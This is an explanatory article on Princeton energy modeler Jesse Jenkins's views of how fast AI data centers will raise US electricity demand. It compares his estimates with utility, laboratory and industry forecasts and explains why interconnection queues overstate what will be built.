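# Jesse Jenkins on Forecasts of Electricity Demand from AI Data Centers

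## Who is Jesse Jenkins, and what does a load forecast measure?

Jesse Jenkins is an energy systems engineer at Princeton University who models the US power grid and often discusses it in podcasts and interviews. Some of his comments are about data centers, the buildings full of servers that run artificial intelligence (AI). The largest now draw as much electricity as a city, and utilities must decide years ahead what to build for them. To help them decide, they use a load forecast, an estimate of future electricity demand. (Engineers use "load" both for the demand and for a customer that creates it.) Jenkins called the growth in demand "very real" in a March 2026 conversation with David Roberts, host of the energy podcast Volts, published as *For data centers, a little flexibility goes a long way* (2026). It is harder to judge how much of any particular forecast to believe, partly because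 people use the word "forecast" for several different numbers.

### Jenkins's work and business interests

Jenkins leads Princeton's Zero-carbon Energy Systems Research and Optimization Laboratory (ZERO Lab). The university made him a tenured associate professor from July 2025, according to the Andlinger Center's *Jesse Jenkins and Egemen Kolemen earn promotions* (2025). His lab works with macro-energy systems models, which typically take a level of electricity demand as given and find the cheapest set of power plants, transmission lines and storage that could meet it. This work makes Jenkins an expert on how a given amount of demand would affect the grid, but gives him less of an advantage in predicting how many data centers AI companies will build, since that number is usually an assumption in such models.

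He also leads the REPEAT Project, which estimates the economic and environmental effects of federal energy and climate policies as politicians propose and enact them. Canary Media, a clean energy news site, says he is a lead author of Net-Zero America, a Princeton study of how the US could reach net-zero greenhouse gas emissions, and has testified before several congressional committees. TIME put him on its list of 100 climate leaders in November 2024, according to Princeton Engineering's *Jesse Jenkins named as top 100 climate leader* (2024).

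Outside the university, Jenkins used to co-host Shift Key regularly with Robinson Meyer, the executive editor of Heatmap News, the news outlet that produces the weekly podcast. They appeared together in a February 13, 2026 episode, but by March 18 the episode notes in Heatmap News' *Shift Key with Robinson Meyer* described Jenkins as an "occasional guest cohost". In November 2026, Heatmap News named Meyer alone as host.

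Jenkins has money at stake in how data centers get their power. The competing-interests statement of *Industrial overcapacity can enable seasonal flexibility in electricity use* (2025), a paper he co-wrote, lists him as co-founder and chief technology officer of Firma Power. According to Climatebase's *Firma Power*, the company combines renewable plants, storage and backup supply into portfolios meant to deliver reliable carbon-free power to very large data centers. Jenkins also sits on the advisory board of Emerald AI and owns equity in it. Emerald AI sells software that lowers a data center's consumption when the grid is near its peak. According to Volts, the software does this by slowing, delaying or moving computing jobs. The company's chief executive, Varun Sivaram, told Fortune (2026) that he founded it after seeing the AI boom outrun the construction of power plants. Jenkins's other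 declared interests include part ownership of DeSolve, which analyzes costs for clean energy ventures and investors, and equity in four more companies he advises, among them a geothermal developer and a maker of heat storage.

Firma Power and Emerald AI both do better if demand grows fast and strains the grid. Firma Power's supply portfolios sell only if new campuses open, and Emerald AI's flexibility is worth little where the grid has spare capacity. If these interests influence Jenkins at all, they push him toward treating the growth as real, the shortage as serious, and flexible data centers with clean supply as the remedy. They give him less reason to defend the highest utility forecasts, because Emerald AI's pitch is that flexible customers need less new construction.

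His research supports the same approach as his investments. The ZERO Lab and two energy software firms, Camus Energy and encoord, studied data centers that bring their own gas turbines, solar panels or batteries. They found that this could sometimes shorten the wait for a grid connection by as much as five years, according to Energy Connects' *Flexible Power Accelerates Data-Center Projects, Princeton Says*. The overlap is only weak evidence of bias, since someone who thinks flexibility works might well both study it and invest in it, but it is a good reason to compare his claims with those of people who have no such investments.

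### Why forecasts matter again

US electricity demand barely grew for about two decades, but by July 2025 it was rising again. Several causes besides AI came up in Heatmap News' *Why We're Worried About Electricity Prices* (2025), an episode Jenkins and Meyer hosted together. Homes had already made most of the easy savings from LED bulbs and other efficiency upgrades, while electric cars, new factories and data centers were adding demand. Meyer recalled in November 2026 that a spring 2024 interview with Jonathan Koomey, an expert on computing and energy, had left him with many rational reasons to doubt that AI would soon be a major source of demand.

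When electricity demand was flat, a poor forecast did limited harm because existing plants could serve the next year's customers about as well as the current year's. Errors do more harm when demand is growing, and data centers leave utilities less time to respond. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* that a large data center can appear within 12 to 24 months, while new power plants and transmission lines usually take three to seven years. Utilities must therefore either commit money before they know which customers will arrive or wait for certainty and often build too late.

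Most data centers are small or mid-sized and affect the grid much as other commercial customers do. The planning trouble comes from a much smaller number of campuses that draw anywhere from many megawatts to a gigawatt (GW), or a billion watts. Jenkins often says that a gigawatt is close to or more than what the whole Pittsburgh metropolitan area uses. Forecast errors about thousands of small customers tend to cancel out, since one shop closes and another opens, but an error about one city-sized customer at a single substation isn't offset by others.

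Older forecasting methods offer little help with AI data centers. Utilities traditionally projected demand from population and economic activity. In the 1970s, after two decades of steady growth, they assumed that growth would continue and ordered nuclear and fossil plants to match. Then energy costs quadrupled, customers conserved, and growth slowed sharply. Bessasparis, Ramirez and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Large Loads in the Age of AI and Data Centers*, borrow the phrase "assumption drag" to describe the models' continued reliance on the old trend. AI data centers present a different difficulty because they are so new that forecasters have hardly any trend to extrapolate.

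### Requests, forecasts, estimates and actual use

Headlines about data center demand draw on four quantities and often do not distinguish them.

A developer who wants grid power files an interconnection request with a utility. The request usually states the most power the site might ever draw, called its nameplate capacity, and joins a queue of other requests. The queue's total shows how much power developers have asked for. It is not a forecast, although news reports sometimes present it as one, because some developers ask several utilities about the same project and others may never find the money to build.

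The utility's load forecast is its judgment of how much of that demand will materialize, and when. This number has the most direct consequences of the four. Regulators consider it when deciding whether a utility may build a plant and charge customers for it. Grid operators, which run the grid and power market of a whole region, use such forecasts to decide how much supply to secure in advance.

Analysts outside the utilities also make estimates. Bessasparis and colleagues work for E3, a consultancy whose clients include utilities, regulators, developers and investors. They start with a list of individual data centers that gives each one's reported power draw, floor area, owner and location, and they check it against data that utilities publish. They then add projects that companies have announced, sorted by whether construction has begun, and regard the result as a conservative lower bound.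 These outside estimates can change within months. Xie and colleagues show three McKinsey projections of US data center capacity, from March, September and December 2024, each higher than the last.

Data centers regularly draw less power than their rated capacity. A new facility takes several years to fill with working equipment, and even then it may never reach its rated maximum. Bessasparis and colleagues cite an analysis by the California utility PG&E in which data centers peaked, on average, at about 67 percent of rated capacity. Xie and colleagues write load = K × s, where K is the data center capacity that companies actually build and s is the fraction of it running in a given hour. Arguments about the queue are mostly about K. A planner who gets K right can still overbuild by setting s at 1, and Roberts notes that conventional utility models assume data centers always consume at their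 rated level.

A hypothetical example shows how much the four can differ. Suppose a developer wants one 1 GW campus and applies to two utilities, so their queues together hold 2 GW. Each utility gives the project a 50 percent chance and enters 0.5 GW in its forecast, so the two forecasts add up to 1 GW. An outside analyst sees that the developer has ordered equipment only for a 0.6 GW first phase and estimates 0.6 GW. When that phase is running, its demand peaks at two thirds of nameplate, or 0.4 GW. The largest figure is five times the smallest, even though nobody made an arithmetic error.

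### Power and energy

Forecasts also use two kinds of unit: gigawatts (GW) measure power, the rate at which a facility draws electricity, and terawatt-hours (TWh) measure energy, the amount it uses over a period. A year has 8,760 hours, so a data center that draws 1 GW all year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh. A data center with a nameplate capacity of 1 GW and a utilization of 40 percent, meaning that it draws 40 percent of that capacity on average, uses about 3.5 TWh a year.

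Converting terawatt-hours to gigawatts is just as sensitive to utilization. An annual consumption of 8.76 TWh could come from 1 GW of data centers running at full power all year or from 2.5 GW running at 40 percent. Anyone who compares a forecast in gigawatts with one in terawatt-hours has to know what utilization each forecaster assumed, and whether the gigawatts refer to nameplate capacity or to peak demand, the highest power drawn at one moment in the year.

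Measured data suggest that the usual assumptions run high. Many planners assume an average draw above 90 percent of what the customer requested. When Bessasparis and colleagues examined meter readings from data centers in one large utility's territory, only two of the facilities averaged more than 90 percent of their own reported peak, and fewer than half averaged more than 80 percent. Since the peak may itself fall short of nameplate, the two gaps multiply. A site that peaks at 67 percent of nameplate and averages 80 percent of that peak has a utilization of about 54 percent and uses some 4.7 TWh a year per gigawatt of nameplate. (This combines figures from two different groups of data centers, so it is an illustration and not a measurement.)

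Peak power largely determines how many plants and lines a region needs, while energy determines how much fuel it burns. The flexibility that interests Jenkins depends on this difference. In the study with Camus Energy, encoord modeled a 500-megawatt data center at each of six sites on a real transmission system. Jenkins told Roberts that the most constrained site would have had to cut its draw from the grid in only 35 hours of the year, or 0.4 percent of the time. Such brief cuts can make a costly grid upgrade unnecessary, but they hardly change annual energy use, so they would barely show up in a forecast in terawatt-hours.

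### Three ways to forecast data center demand

Utilities mostly add up customer requests and then discount them. Bessasparis and colleagues describe several ways of doing so:

- Georgia Power assigns each project probabilities for whether it will choose that location and that supplier, when it will start and how large it will be. It then runs thousands of simulations and adds the median result to its ordinary forecast.
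- Arizona Public Service makes a separate forecast for each of its very large, steadily running customers, using contract milestones and a discount for uncertainty.
- AEP Ohio counts only customers who have signed both a letter of agreement and a contract for electric service.
- Dominion Energy models high and low cases for each group of customers and blends them into a middle one.

This approach is very useful for showing where demand may appear, but its weakness is that it starts from what customers intend to build. The discounts should be based on how many past requests led to working data centers, but Bessasparis and colleagues find that little such data exists. Counting only signed contracts avoids some of the guesswork, but it leaves out customers who haven't signed yet, so the forecast may be too low for later years.

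A second approach counts chips. The analyst estimates how many AI processors manufacturers will ship, multiplies by the power each one needs, adds an allowance for cooling and the rest of the server, and assumes what share will run in the United States. For example, a million chips at one kilowatt each need 1 GW, or 1.5 GW with a 50 percent allowance for everything around them. Chip counts are a useful check on the queue because a data center without chips draws almost nothing, even if it has applied to several utilities. But they work only a few years ahead, because factory output is hard to foresee beyond that. They can also overstate new demand, since some new chips replace old ones and some may wait in storage for power. Jenkins separates two obstacles for a data center, getting enough transmission capacity at its site and getting enough generation to supply it. A national chip count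 is almost no help with the first, which depends on location.

The remaining method models installed equipment. Researchers estimate how many servers, storage drives, network devices and cooling systems are in place, how much power each type draws and how heavily it is used, and then project purchases, retirements and efficiency gains. Of the three methods, this one is closest to actual consumption, and it covers ordinary computing as well as AI. But it depends on information that companies tend to keep to themselves, so even the figure for current use is partly an estimate. Bessasparis and colleagues note that the United States has no complete inventory of its data centers and their electricity use, and before 2023 most grid authorities outside the main data center regions did not track data centers separately.

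Efficiency is even harder to project. A better chip or a more efficient AI model uses less energy per task, but it also makes AI cheaper, which may lead people to use more of it. Xie and colleagues conclude that such advances often widen the range of plausible futures because they can either raise or lower total demand.

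## How much demand growth does Jenkins think is real?

Jenkins expects fast growth, but less than utilities do. In March 2026 he put the rise in US peak demand at 100 GW or more by 2030, while utilities' forecasts added up to 166 GW. Both numbers cover every kind of customer, including data centers. His earlier figures were in percent per year or terawatt-hours and depended on which federal policies survived, so comparing them with the 2026 figure takes some conversion.

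### His statements from 2024 to 2026

In April 2024, Jenkins and Meyer interviewed Jonathan Koomey for Heatmap's *A Skeptic's Take on AI and Energy Growth*. They discussed why AI might not break the electricity system and how long people have worried about computing's energy use. The published summary doesn't include Jenkins's own opinion, and interviewing Koomey doesn't imply that Jenkins agrees with him.

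In May 2025, Congress was debating whether to repeal the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 law that subsidized clean electricity and electric vehicles. Jenkins said "the growth is coming" whether or not the tax credits lasted. In Heatmap's *How the GOP Megabill Would Reshape the U.S. Energy Economy*, he said that electricity demand would grow by more than 2.5 percent a year after a repeal, and by as much as 3.7 percent if the existing policies stayed. Demand would be between a third and a half higher by 2035.

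Data centers were part of that growth. Jenkins estimated that they would add about 250 TWh a year by 2030 and 400 TWh by 2035, or roughly one percentage point of annual growth. Electric vehicles would add 400 to 500 TWh by 2035, even without the subsidies. The United States uses roughly 4,200 TWh a year, so growth of a third would be about 1,400 TWh, and data centers would account for a little under a third of that increase. On these estimates, demand would still grow if AI spending collapsed, but more slowly.

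He also acknowledged that his team did not foresee the AI-driven growth in data centers when it modeled the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022. The team had since revised its estimates several times, and he said the new ones had "a nice error bar around them as well".

Two months later, Jenkins published a lower projection in *Impacts of the One Big Beautiful Bill On The US Energy Transition*, a REPEAT Project report (Jenkins, Farbes and Haley 2025). The report projected that electricity consumption would grow 2.0 percent a year from 2024 to 2035, ending 25 percent higher, under the law that Congress had just passed, which repealed most of the tax credits. Growth averaged 0.4 percent a year from 2005 to 2024 and 2.4 percent from 1980 to 2005, according to the report, so the projected rate is five times the recent one but below that of the earlier period. Heatmap News said the coming growth would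 be the fastest since the 1970s, which fits Jenkins's higher cases better than this central one.

The July report also has a high-demand case, with 257 TWh more data center demand in 2030 and 356 TWh more in 2035. Adding the 356 TWh to the central case raises growth from 2.0 to about 2.6 percent a year, close to the "over 2.5%" that Jenkins gave in May. The July figure may therefore be lower mostly because the report counts part of the data center growth only in the high-demand case, not because Jenkins changed his mind.

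Jenkins and colleagues took the extra data center demand from a Goldman Sachs report of May 2024. Their projections show how such demand would affect the grid, but they are not independent evidence that it will appear. The report was also more than a year old by then, and forecasters were revising their numbers every few months.

On the podcast at the end of July 2025, Jenkins repeated the 2 percent figure and said growth could be faster if AI demand met the industry's "expectations or hopes". Meyer then asked what would have to happen for electricity prices not to rise. He described a scenario in which the AI boom fades, speculative developers drop out, the new law hurts electric car sales, factories close or never open, and a recession follows. Jenkins replied that this was a story of "anemic economic opportunity", and that anyone not counting on the economy falling apart should expect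 higher prices.

His reply is an argument against Meyer's scenario, in which several industries have to shrink together. It doesn't address the milder possibility that AI companies prosper but need less electricity than expected because their chips and models improve. It also doesn't rule out that utilities have counted too many projects. In either case, demand could fall well short of the forecasts while the economy did fine.

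In March 2026 Jenkins gave Roberts a higher figure, telling him to expect "100 plus gigawatts of peak demand growth by 2030, most likely". He did not name a source or a starting year at the time, or say how much of the growth would come from data centers.

In the same conversation he doubted that many of the data centers planned around their own gas plants would work out as intended. An off-grid campus adds nothing to the peak that grid operators must serve unless its developer gives up on the turbines and connects to the grid after all.

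### How 100 GW compares with the utilities' forecasts

The consultancy Grid Strategies publishes the best-known total of utilities' forecasts. Its *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) found that utilities expected peak demand to grow by 166 GW over five years, or 3.7 percent a year. Three years earlier, the five-year total was only 24 GW. Data centers made up about 55 percent of the new total, or roughly 90 GW, whereas market analysts expected them to add only about 60 to 65 GW. The next section explains why utilities' totals tend to run high.

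Jenkins's 100 GW is about three fifths of the utilities' total of 166 GW, though neither Jenkins nor Grid Strategies compares the two figures. Five years of growth at 3.7 percent a year raises peak demand by about 20 percent. If that increase is 166 GW, peak demand starts at about 830 GW. Adding 100 GW over the same five years is then a 12 percent increase, or roughly 2.3 percent a year.

This assumes Jenkins was counting from the same year as Grid Strategies and meant the same kind of peak. It also treats 100 GW as his estimate, although "100 plus" is a minimum. If he was counting from 2026 or meant 130 GW, the rate would be about 2.9 percent.

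Jenkins's March 2026 figure of 2.3 percent is for growth in peak demand, while the 2.0 percent that he and his colleagues projected in July 2025 is for growth in annual energy use. Data centers run more steadily than homes and offices, so they raise annual energy use proportionally more than they raise the peak. Grid Strategies found this in the utilities' forecasts, where energy use grows by 5.7 percent a year and the peak by only 3.7 percent. At the same ratio, peak growth of 2.3 percent would mean energy growth of about 3.5 percent. The ratio would be smaller if data centers made up less of the growth than utilities expect, but the 2026 figure still probably implies faster growth than Jenkins's central case from July 2025. It may be nearer the top of the range he gave in May 2025.

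It is harder to tell how much he discounts the forecasts for data centers in particular. The utilities' total includes about 75 GW of growth from other customers. If all of that growth happens, a total increase of 100 GW leaves only 25 GW for data centers, well under half of the 60 to 65 GW that market analysts expected. If data centers add as much as the analysts expected, other customers add only 35 to 40 GW. Jenkins must therefore expect a total well above 100 GW, less growth from other customers than utilities do, or very few new data centers. The last seems unlikely, because he describes connecting data centers as one of the grid's main problems.

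Near-term federal forecasts are much closer to Jenkins's 2025 projection than to the utilities'. In January 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, expected electricity use to grow by 1 percent that year and 3 percent in 2027, according to OK Energy Today's *EIA—Data Centers fuel strongest 4-year growth in US electricity demand* (2026). After two such years, consumption would have to grow by about 8 percent a year until 2030 to match the utilities' forecasts, but by only 2 percent a year to match Jenkins's 2 percent path. Even a 3.5 percent path, which is the growth in energy use that his 100 GW may imply, would require about 4.5 percent a year from 2028.

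Given the EIA's numbers, the utilities' forecasts depend on a very sharp acceleration in demand growth. They could still be right, because many of the largest campuses are due to open late in the decade. Jenkins's own short-term expectations also look slightly high. In July 2025 he cited an EIA forecast of more than 2 percent growth for both 2025 and 2026, but by January the agency expected only half that for 2026.

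### What other forecasters expect from data centers

Most other forecasts cover only data centers and give their total share of US electricity use, so they aren't directly comparable to Jenkins's 100 GW. The table separates added demand from total demand.

| Source | Customers | Added demand by 2030 | Total demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jenkins to Roberts, March 2026 | All | 100 GW of peak or more | |
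| Grid Strategies, 2025 | All | 166 GW of peak | |
| Grid Strategies, 2025 | Data centers | About 90 GW of peak | |
| Jenkins and colleagues, July 2025, high case | Data centers | 257 TWh a year | |
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, December 2024 | Data centers | | 6.7–12.0% of US electricity in 2028 |
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, June 2026 | Data centers | | 11.8% in 2030 (range 9.5–15.3%) |
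| EPRI, 2026 | Data centers | | 9–17% in 2030 |
| Rhodium Group, April 2026 | Data centers | | 10% of generation in 2030, or 14% in a high case |

The most detailed of these is Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026). The laboratory's researchers model installed equipment, starting from planned shipments. Their reference case is 649 TWh in 2030, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh.

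They also changed their assumptions one at a time to see which mattered most. Raising the number of specialized graphics chips added only 15 TWh to the estimate. Lowering the forecast for equipment installations removed 71 TWh, and assuming a shorter working life for AI chips removed 59 TWh. Assuming that AI servers are used more heavily and draw more power when idle had the largest effect, adding 133 TWh. A good forecast therefore depends heavily on how much owners use their chips, as well as on how many chips manufacturers will sell.

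EPRI, a research institute that works closely with utilities, used a different method in *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026). It collected state-level data on data centers that were operating, under construction or planned, and varied the share of projects that would be finished. The low scenario assumes that most projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning are running by 2030, according to E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. Across the scenarios, data centers use 9 to 17 percent of US electricity in 2030, up from 4 to 5 percent today.

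EPRI found that its new range was roughly consistent with the laboratory's December 2024 projections through 2028. This agreement is fairly good evidence that the near-term growth is real, because one group counted equipment and the other counted building projects. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) uses a baseline case of 10 percent and a high case of 14 percent for 2030, both within EPRI's range.

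Data centers' share of electricity consumption can mislead because it also depends on how fast other demand grows. If 649 TWh is 11.8 percent of the total, the laboratory must be assuming that national consumption will be about 5,500 TWh in 2030, about 30 percent more than now. If total consumption instead grew by 2 percent a year, as in the REPEAT Project's central case, the same data centers would use about 14 percent of it.

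By these newer estimates, Jenkins's 2025 assumptions about data centers were low. Today's data centers use perhaps 170 to 210 TWh a year, if EPRI's share of 4 to 5 percent is right. Adding the 257 TWh from the REPEAT high case gives roughly 430 to 470 TWh in 2030, which is below the laboratory's range. This assumes the 257 TWh is growth from today's level, as Jenkins's remarks in May 2025 suggest. His move to a larger total in 2026 is consistent with the newer evidence, although he has not explained it that way.

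### Koomey's doubts and the upward revisions

Koomey remains the best-known skeptic of high forecasts. In *New report out today*, Koomey (2026) summarized a guide for regulators that he wrote with colleagues at his firm and the energy group GridLab. He starts from the fact that data center electricity use equals the amount of computing people want multiplied by the electricity each unit of computing needs, and both are uncertain. If computing grows tenfold by 2030, electricity use doubles if efficiency improves fivefold, but doesn't grow at all if efficiency improves tenfold. A forecaster who slightly overestimates computing and slightly underestimates efficiency can therefore greatly overestimate electricity use.

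He also notes that analysts have long overestimated the energy use of information technology. In 1999, according to Latitude Media, two researchers claimed that the internet would use half of all US electricity within a decade. Koomey was on the Lawrence Berkeley team that debunked the claim. He adds that duplicate requests may be inflating the current forecasts, and he urges regulators to check the assumptions behind any projection of explosive growth. Koomey and Masanet also complain in *Understanding AI Energy Use* that many recent assessments of AI's effects lack rigor.

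This is mainly a reason to doubt precise forecasts. Koomey told St. John, in *Utilities are flying blind on data center demand. That's a big problem*, that there were few credible answers about how much demand would rise, so the increase could be large or small. His own summary also contains evidence of fast growth. Data centers' share of US electricity use more than doubled, from about 2 percent in 2020 to about 4.4 percent in 2023, despite efficiency gains in those years.

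Since then, forecasters have mostly had to raise their numbers. EPRI's latest range for 2030 is about 60 percent higher than its 2024 range. It attributes the increase to record levels of development over the previous 18 months. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, raised its data center forecast by 83 percent in the seven months to July 2026. The utilities' five-year total grew almost sevenfold in three years.

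These revisions are weaker evidence than they look. Forecasters read each other's work and react to the same announcements, so several can be wrong together. A rush of speculative requests would raise the utilities' total just as real projects would.

Actual demand is more convincing, and so far it has also been high. S&P Global reported in May 2026 that the grid power supplied to US data centers rose by 25 percent in 2025, to about 64.4 GW. In June 2025, with only half the year left, its analysts had forecast 58 GW, about 10 percent too low. This is evidence against the idea that forecasters always exaggerate.

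The 64.4 GW is probably closer to capacity than to average consumption, though. Data centers drawing that much all year would use about 560 TWh, nearly three times what EPRI's share implies for today. *Grid Impacts of High Load Factor Load* (2026), a memo from the data center developer CloudHQ, estimates that more than 50 GW of data centers are installed, which is probably also closer to capacity. S&P Global's data therefore show that companies are building faster than expected, but are weaker evidence of how much electricity they use once the buildings are open.

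Timing also limits how much efficiency can slow demand growth before 2030. E&E News reported that companies would have to adopt even a much more efficient server very quickly for it to make a large difference through 2028, because they order equipment and plan supply chains well in advance. Koomey's argument is therefore stronger against the projections for 2035, including the REPEAT Project's, than against Jenkins's 100 GW by 2030. By 2035 companies will have replaced most of the chips now in use, and nobody knows how efficient the new ones will be or how much more computing people will want.

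Politics could also hold demand down, and much sooner. In August 2026 the governor of Texas imposed a moratorium on data center construction. The EIA lowered its demand outlook for the state in response, but still expected record national demand in 2026 and 2027, according to Semafor's *US power demand to hit new highs on data center buildout* (2026). S&P Global had expected Texas data centers to grow by 36 percent in 2026, to 13.5 GW. Jenkins gave his 100 GW figure five months before the moratorium, so it doesn't account for any Texas projects that the moratorium delays past 2030.

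## Why do requests for power exceed what will be built?

Data center developers have asked ERCOT, which runs the grid in most of Texas, for more than 420 GW of power. Peak demand from all of ERCOT's customers is near 91 GW. The United States added only about 10 GW of data center capacity in 2025, according to Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-guided real-time AC optimal transmission switching*. At that pace, the country would take about 42 years to build the capacity requested in Texas alone.

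Virginia's numbers are smaller but similarly out of proportion to demand. The columnist Kelly-Detwiler reported that Dominion Energy had over 40 GW of data center contracts there in December 2024, 88 percent more than in July, while its record peak demand that year was just over 23 GW. The contracts therefore grew by about 19 GW in five months, nearly twice what the whole country added in 2025.

Some requests duplicate others, and some are for projects that have no customer. Even real projects start slowly and rarely draw all the power requested for them.

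### Duplicate requests

A developer who doesn't know which utility can connect a project soonest has good reason to ask several. Utilities traditionally handled applications in the order they arrived and required little of applicants, according to the Belfer Center, a Harvard research center. When good sites became scarce, developers responded by filing several requests for one project. Xie and colleagues consider this rational, since the developer can't be sure of the power supply, price or permits at any one site. Koomey told St. John that a developer may take the same project to five or more utilities.

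An extra application also costs very little compared with the value of opening a data center early. Astrid Atkinson, the chief executive of Camus Energy, told Roberts that opening a 1 GW one a year sooner is worth about $7 billion.

Utilities can discount for duplicates, but each one sees only its own application. Suppose a rich technology company offers a 1 GW campus to five utilities and will choose one of them. The utilities should count the project at 20 percent on average. If each one instead counts it at 60 percent because the company's finances are excellent, the five forecasts together contain 3 GW for a 1 GW campus. The company's wealth is good evidence that the campus will open somewhere, but little evidence of which utility will serve it. Allison Clements, a former federal energy regulator quoted by St. John, said that even within a single data center cluster nobody has a reliable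 record of how much power the projects will need.

Jenkins told Roberts that developers used to look for places where the grid had room for them, and that such places have run out for the largest campuses. That would give developers a reason to apply in more places, but Jenkins did not draw that conclusion, and he appears to have said nothing on record about duplicate requests.

### Speculative requests

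In March 2025, Jenkins and Meyer discussed the data center business with Peter Freed, who directed energy strategy at Meta until 2024, in Heatmap's *What's Really Holding Back New Data Centers* (2025). The episode notes link to a piece by Freed and Clements on how to reduce speculation. When Freed returned in February 2026, in an episode without Jenkins, Meyer recalled that speculation had been a main theme of the earlier conversation. He credited Freed with describing "two guys in a pickup truck" who announce that they are data center developers and are promptly included in everyone's calculations.

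Jenkins doesn't seem to have said how common such requests are. The closest he came was in March 2026, when Roberts asked whether making data centers bring their own power would drive out the people in the pickup truck. Atkinson replied that the market has few really small players, and Jenkins added, "Not anymore." But he was talking about the size of developers, and large companies can also request power for projects they never build.

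Freed told Heatmap that maybe 10 percent of proposed projects would become fully built campuses. Projects fail because they get stuck in permitting, neighbors oppose them, the utility takes too long or the developer can't raise the money. He also thought the wildest behavior was easing, because newcomers with a promising site now more often find an experienced partner. His 10 percent figure is an insider's judgment, not a count, and it excludes campuses that open at part of their planned size.

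The closest historical record comes from power plants. Wind, solar and storage developers also join several queues at once, and Xie and colleagues note that less than a quarter of these developers' projects have reached operation. If a quarter of the Texas requests became working data centers, they would total 105 GW. At Freed's 10 percent, they would total 42 GW, almost half of ERCOT's present peak, so demand could still grow very fast even if nine tenths of the queue is never built.

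Jenkins openly doubts only one group of projects, the campuses planned around their own gas plants. He told Roberts that the energy data company Halcyon was tracking 85 GW of planned gas plants, and that a fast-growing share of them were on data center sites. His doubts aren't a reason to lower a load forecast, though. Freed said that almost all of the on-site plants are meant to serve only until a grid connection arrives, which means that many of the campuses would end up on the grid even if their plans succeeded.

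### Slow starts and partial use

A forecast can also be too high even when every project in it is real. In *Large Load Growth*, a presentation hosted by EPRI, Quinlan (2026) gives the example of a data center that requests 800 megawatts (MW) by 2029. Quinlan, a consultant at GQS New Energy Strategies, describes one scenario in which the site takes five years to build up and uses 70 percent of its request, or 560 MW, and another in which it takes seven years and uses 50 percent, or 400 MW.

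The table assumes that demand rises in a straight line from zero, which is a simplification.

| Years after opening | Requested | Five-year ramp, 70% use | Seven-year ramp, 50% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 MW | 112 MW | 57 MW |
| 3 | 800 MW | 336 MW | 171 MW |
| 5 | 800 MW | 560 MW | 286 MW |
| 7 | 800 MW | 560 MW | 400 MW |

A utility that planned for the full request would have 464 to 629 MW of excess capacity after three years. Part of that excess would disappear as the site filled up, but the remaining 240 to 400 MW would be permanent unless the customer later expanded.

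Jenkins told Roberts that a gigawatt data center comes on in stages, "over the course of probably two or three years". He was explaining why it helps to buy supply in small amounts, but the point also applies to forecasts. If a 1 GW campus opens at the start of 2029 and builds up evenly over three years, it will be drawing about 670 MW at the end of 2030. His ramp is much shorter than either of Quinlan's, so on his account slow starts should distort a forecast for 2030 but matter little for 2035.

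In that interview, Atkinson estimated that most data centers use about 40 percent of their nameplate capacity on average. Sites that train AI models are an exception, because they run at full power for a period and may then shut down. But she said most sites in the queue are for cloud computing or answering users' requests, and their demand rises and falls with customer activity.

Jenkins neither endorsed nor disputed the 40 percent. He added that cooling contributes to the gap. A site with 800 MW of computing might need 150 to 250 MW of cooling at its peak, and much less in mild weather. Its nameplate capacity would have to be 950 to 1,050 MW, and part of that would go unused for most of the year.

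Neither point justifies cutting a peak forecast by 60 percent. Atkinson's figure is an average, but the utility has to meet the site's demand when the grid is under the most strain. Where demand peaks in summer, that tends to be on a very hot day, when the site's cooling system is also working hardest. Lower cooling needs in milder weather therefore reduce a site's annual energy use more than its contribution to a summer peak. A utility whose peak comes on winter mornings could reasonably subtract more from its forecast.

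### Shortages of equipment and labor

Developers can request power faster than they can get the equipment and workers needed to build data centers. McKinsey's *Powering AI* notes that requests often outpace the supply of chips. Freed named transformers, circuit breakers and skilled electricians as bottlenecks, and said that five people in the industry would probably give five different answers about which is the worst.

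Shortages inflate forecasts when utilities judge projects one at a time. Suppose twenty utilities each have a 1 GW project with land and money in place, but manufacturers can deliver transformers for only twelve of them by 2030. Each utility can reasonably expect its own project to open on time, but eight will be wrong. Those eight projects may still open later, so a shortage mostly inflates the near-term forecast. Utilities' actual forecasts add up to roughly 90 GW of new data center demand nationally in five years, or 18 GW a year, nearly double the 2025 pace. That isn't impossible, since manufacturers are expanding, but many supply chains would have to grow quickly at once.

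Jenkins talks most about the shortage in the grid. He described developers refurbishing engines from retired aircraft and considering marine diesels, and took this as a sign that they were desperate because grid connections take so long. He also said gas turbines were getting more expensive. He did not discuss chips, transformers or electricians in that interview.

Freed disagrees with this emphasis. He has never expected power to be the main bottleneck, because the industry keeps finding new ways to generate it. The disagreement matters for forecasts. If Jenkins is right, faster connections would allow more data centers to open, and demand would rise toward the amount requested. If chips or electricians are the real limit, faster connections would change where data centers go and how they get their power, but wouldn't add many.

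### Does a padded queue make the forecast too high?

Inflated requests do not necessarily make forecasts too high, because forecasters know about these problems and already discount for them. If nine tenths of the power requested in a queue is for projects that will never be built, and the utility counts only the other tenth, its forecast is right. Texas planners clearly discount their queue. Adding its 420 GW to ERCOT's present peak would make the peak more than five times as high, while the planners expected annual energy demand to more than double from its 2025 level, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact on the grid* (2026). That is still an extraordinary increase, and ERCOT has expressed doubts about its 2026 forecast.

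Bessasparis and colleagues at E3 recommend that forecasters publish a credible range instead of a single outcome. Some utilities sort their projects by likelihood. Exelon, for example, expects 11 GW of "high-probability" data center demand over ten years. Atkinson advises treating even forecasts like this one with some skepticism, according to Utility Dive.

The best evidence on whether the discounts are large enough comes from PJM. Its forecast starts from local economic activity and the spread of electric cars. PJM then adds the large customers that its utilities report, and these additions now influence the result more than anything else, according to the R Street Institute's *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts*. They also affect how much supply PJM buys in its capacity auction. A PJM planning manager said the number of utility zones reporting data centers rose from two or three to ten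 within a couple of years.

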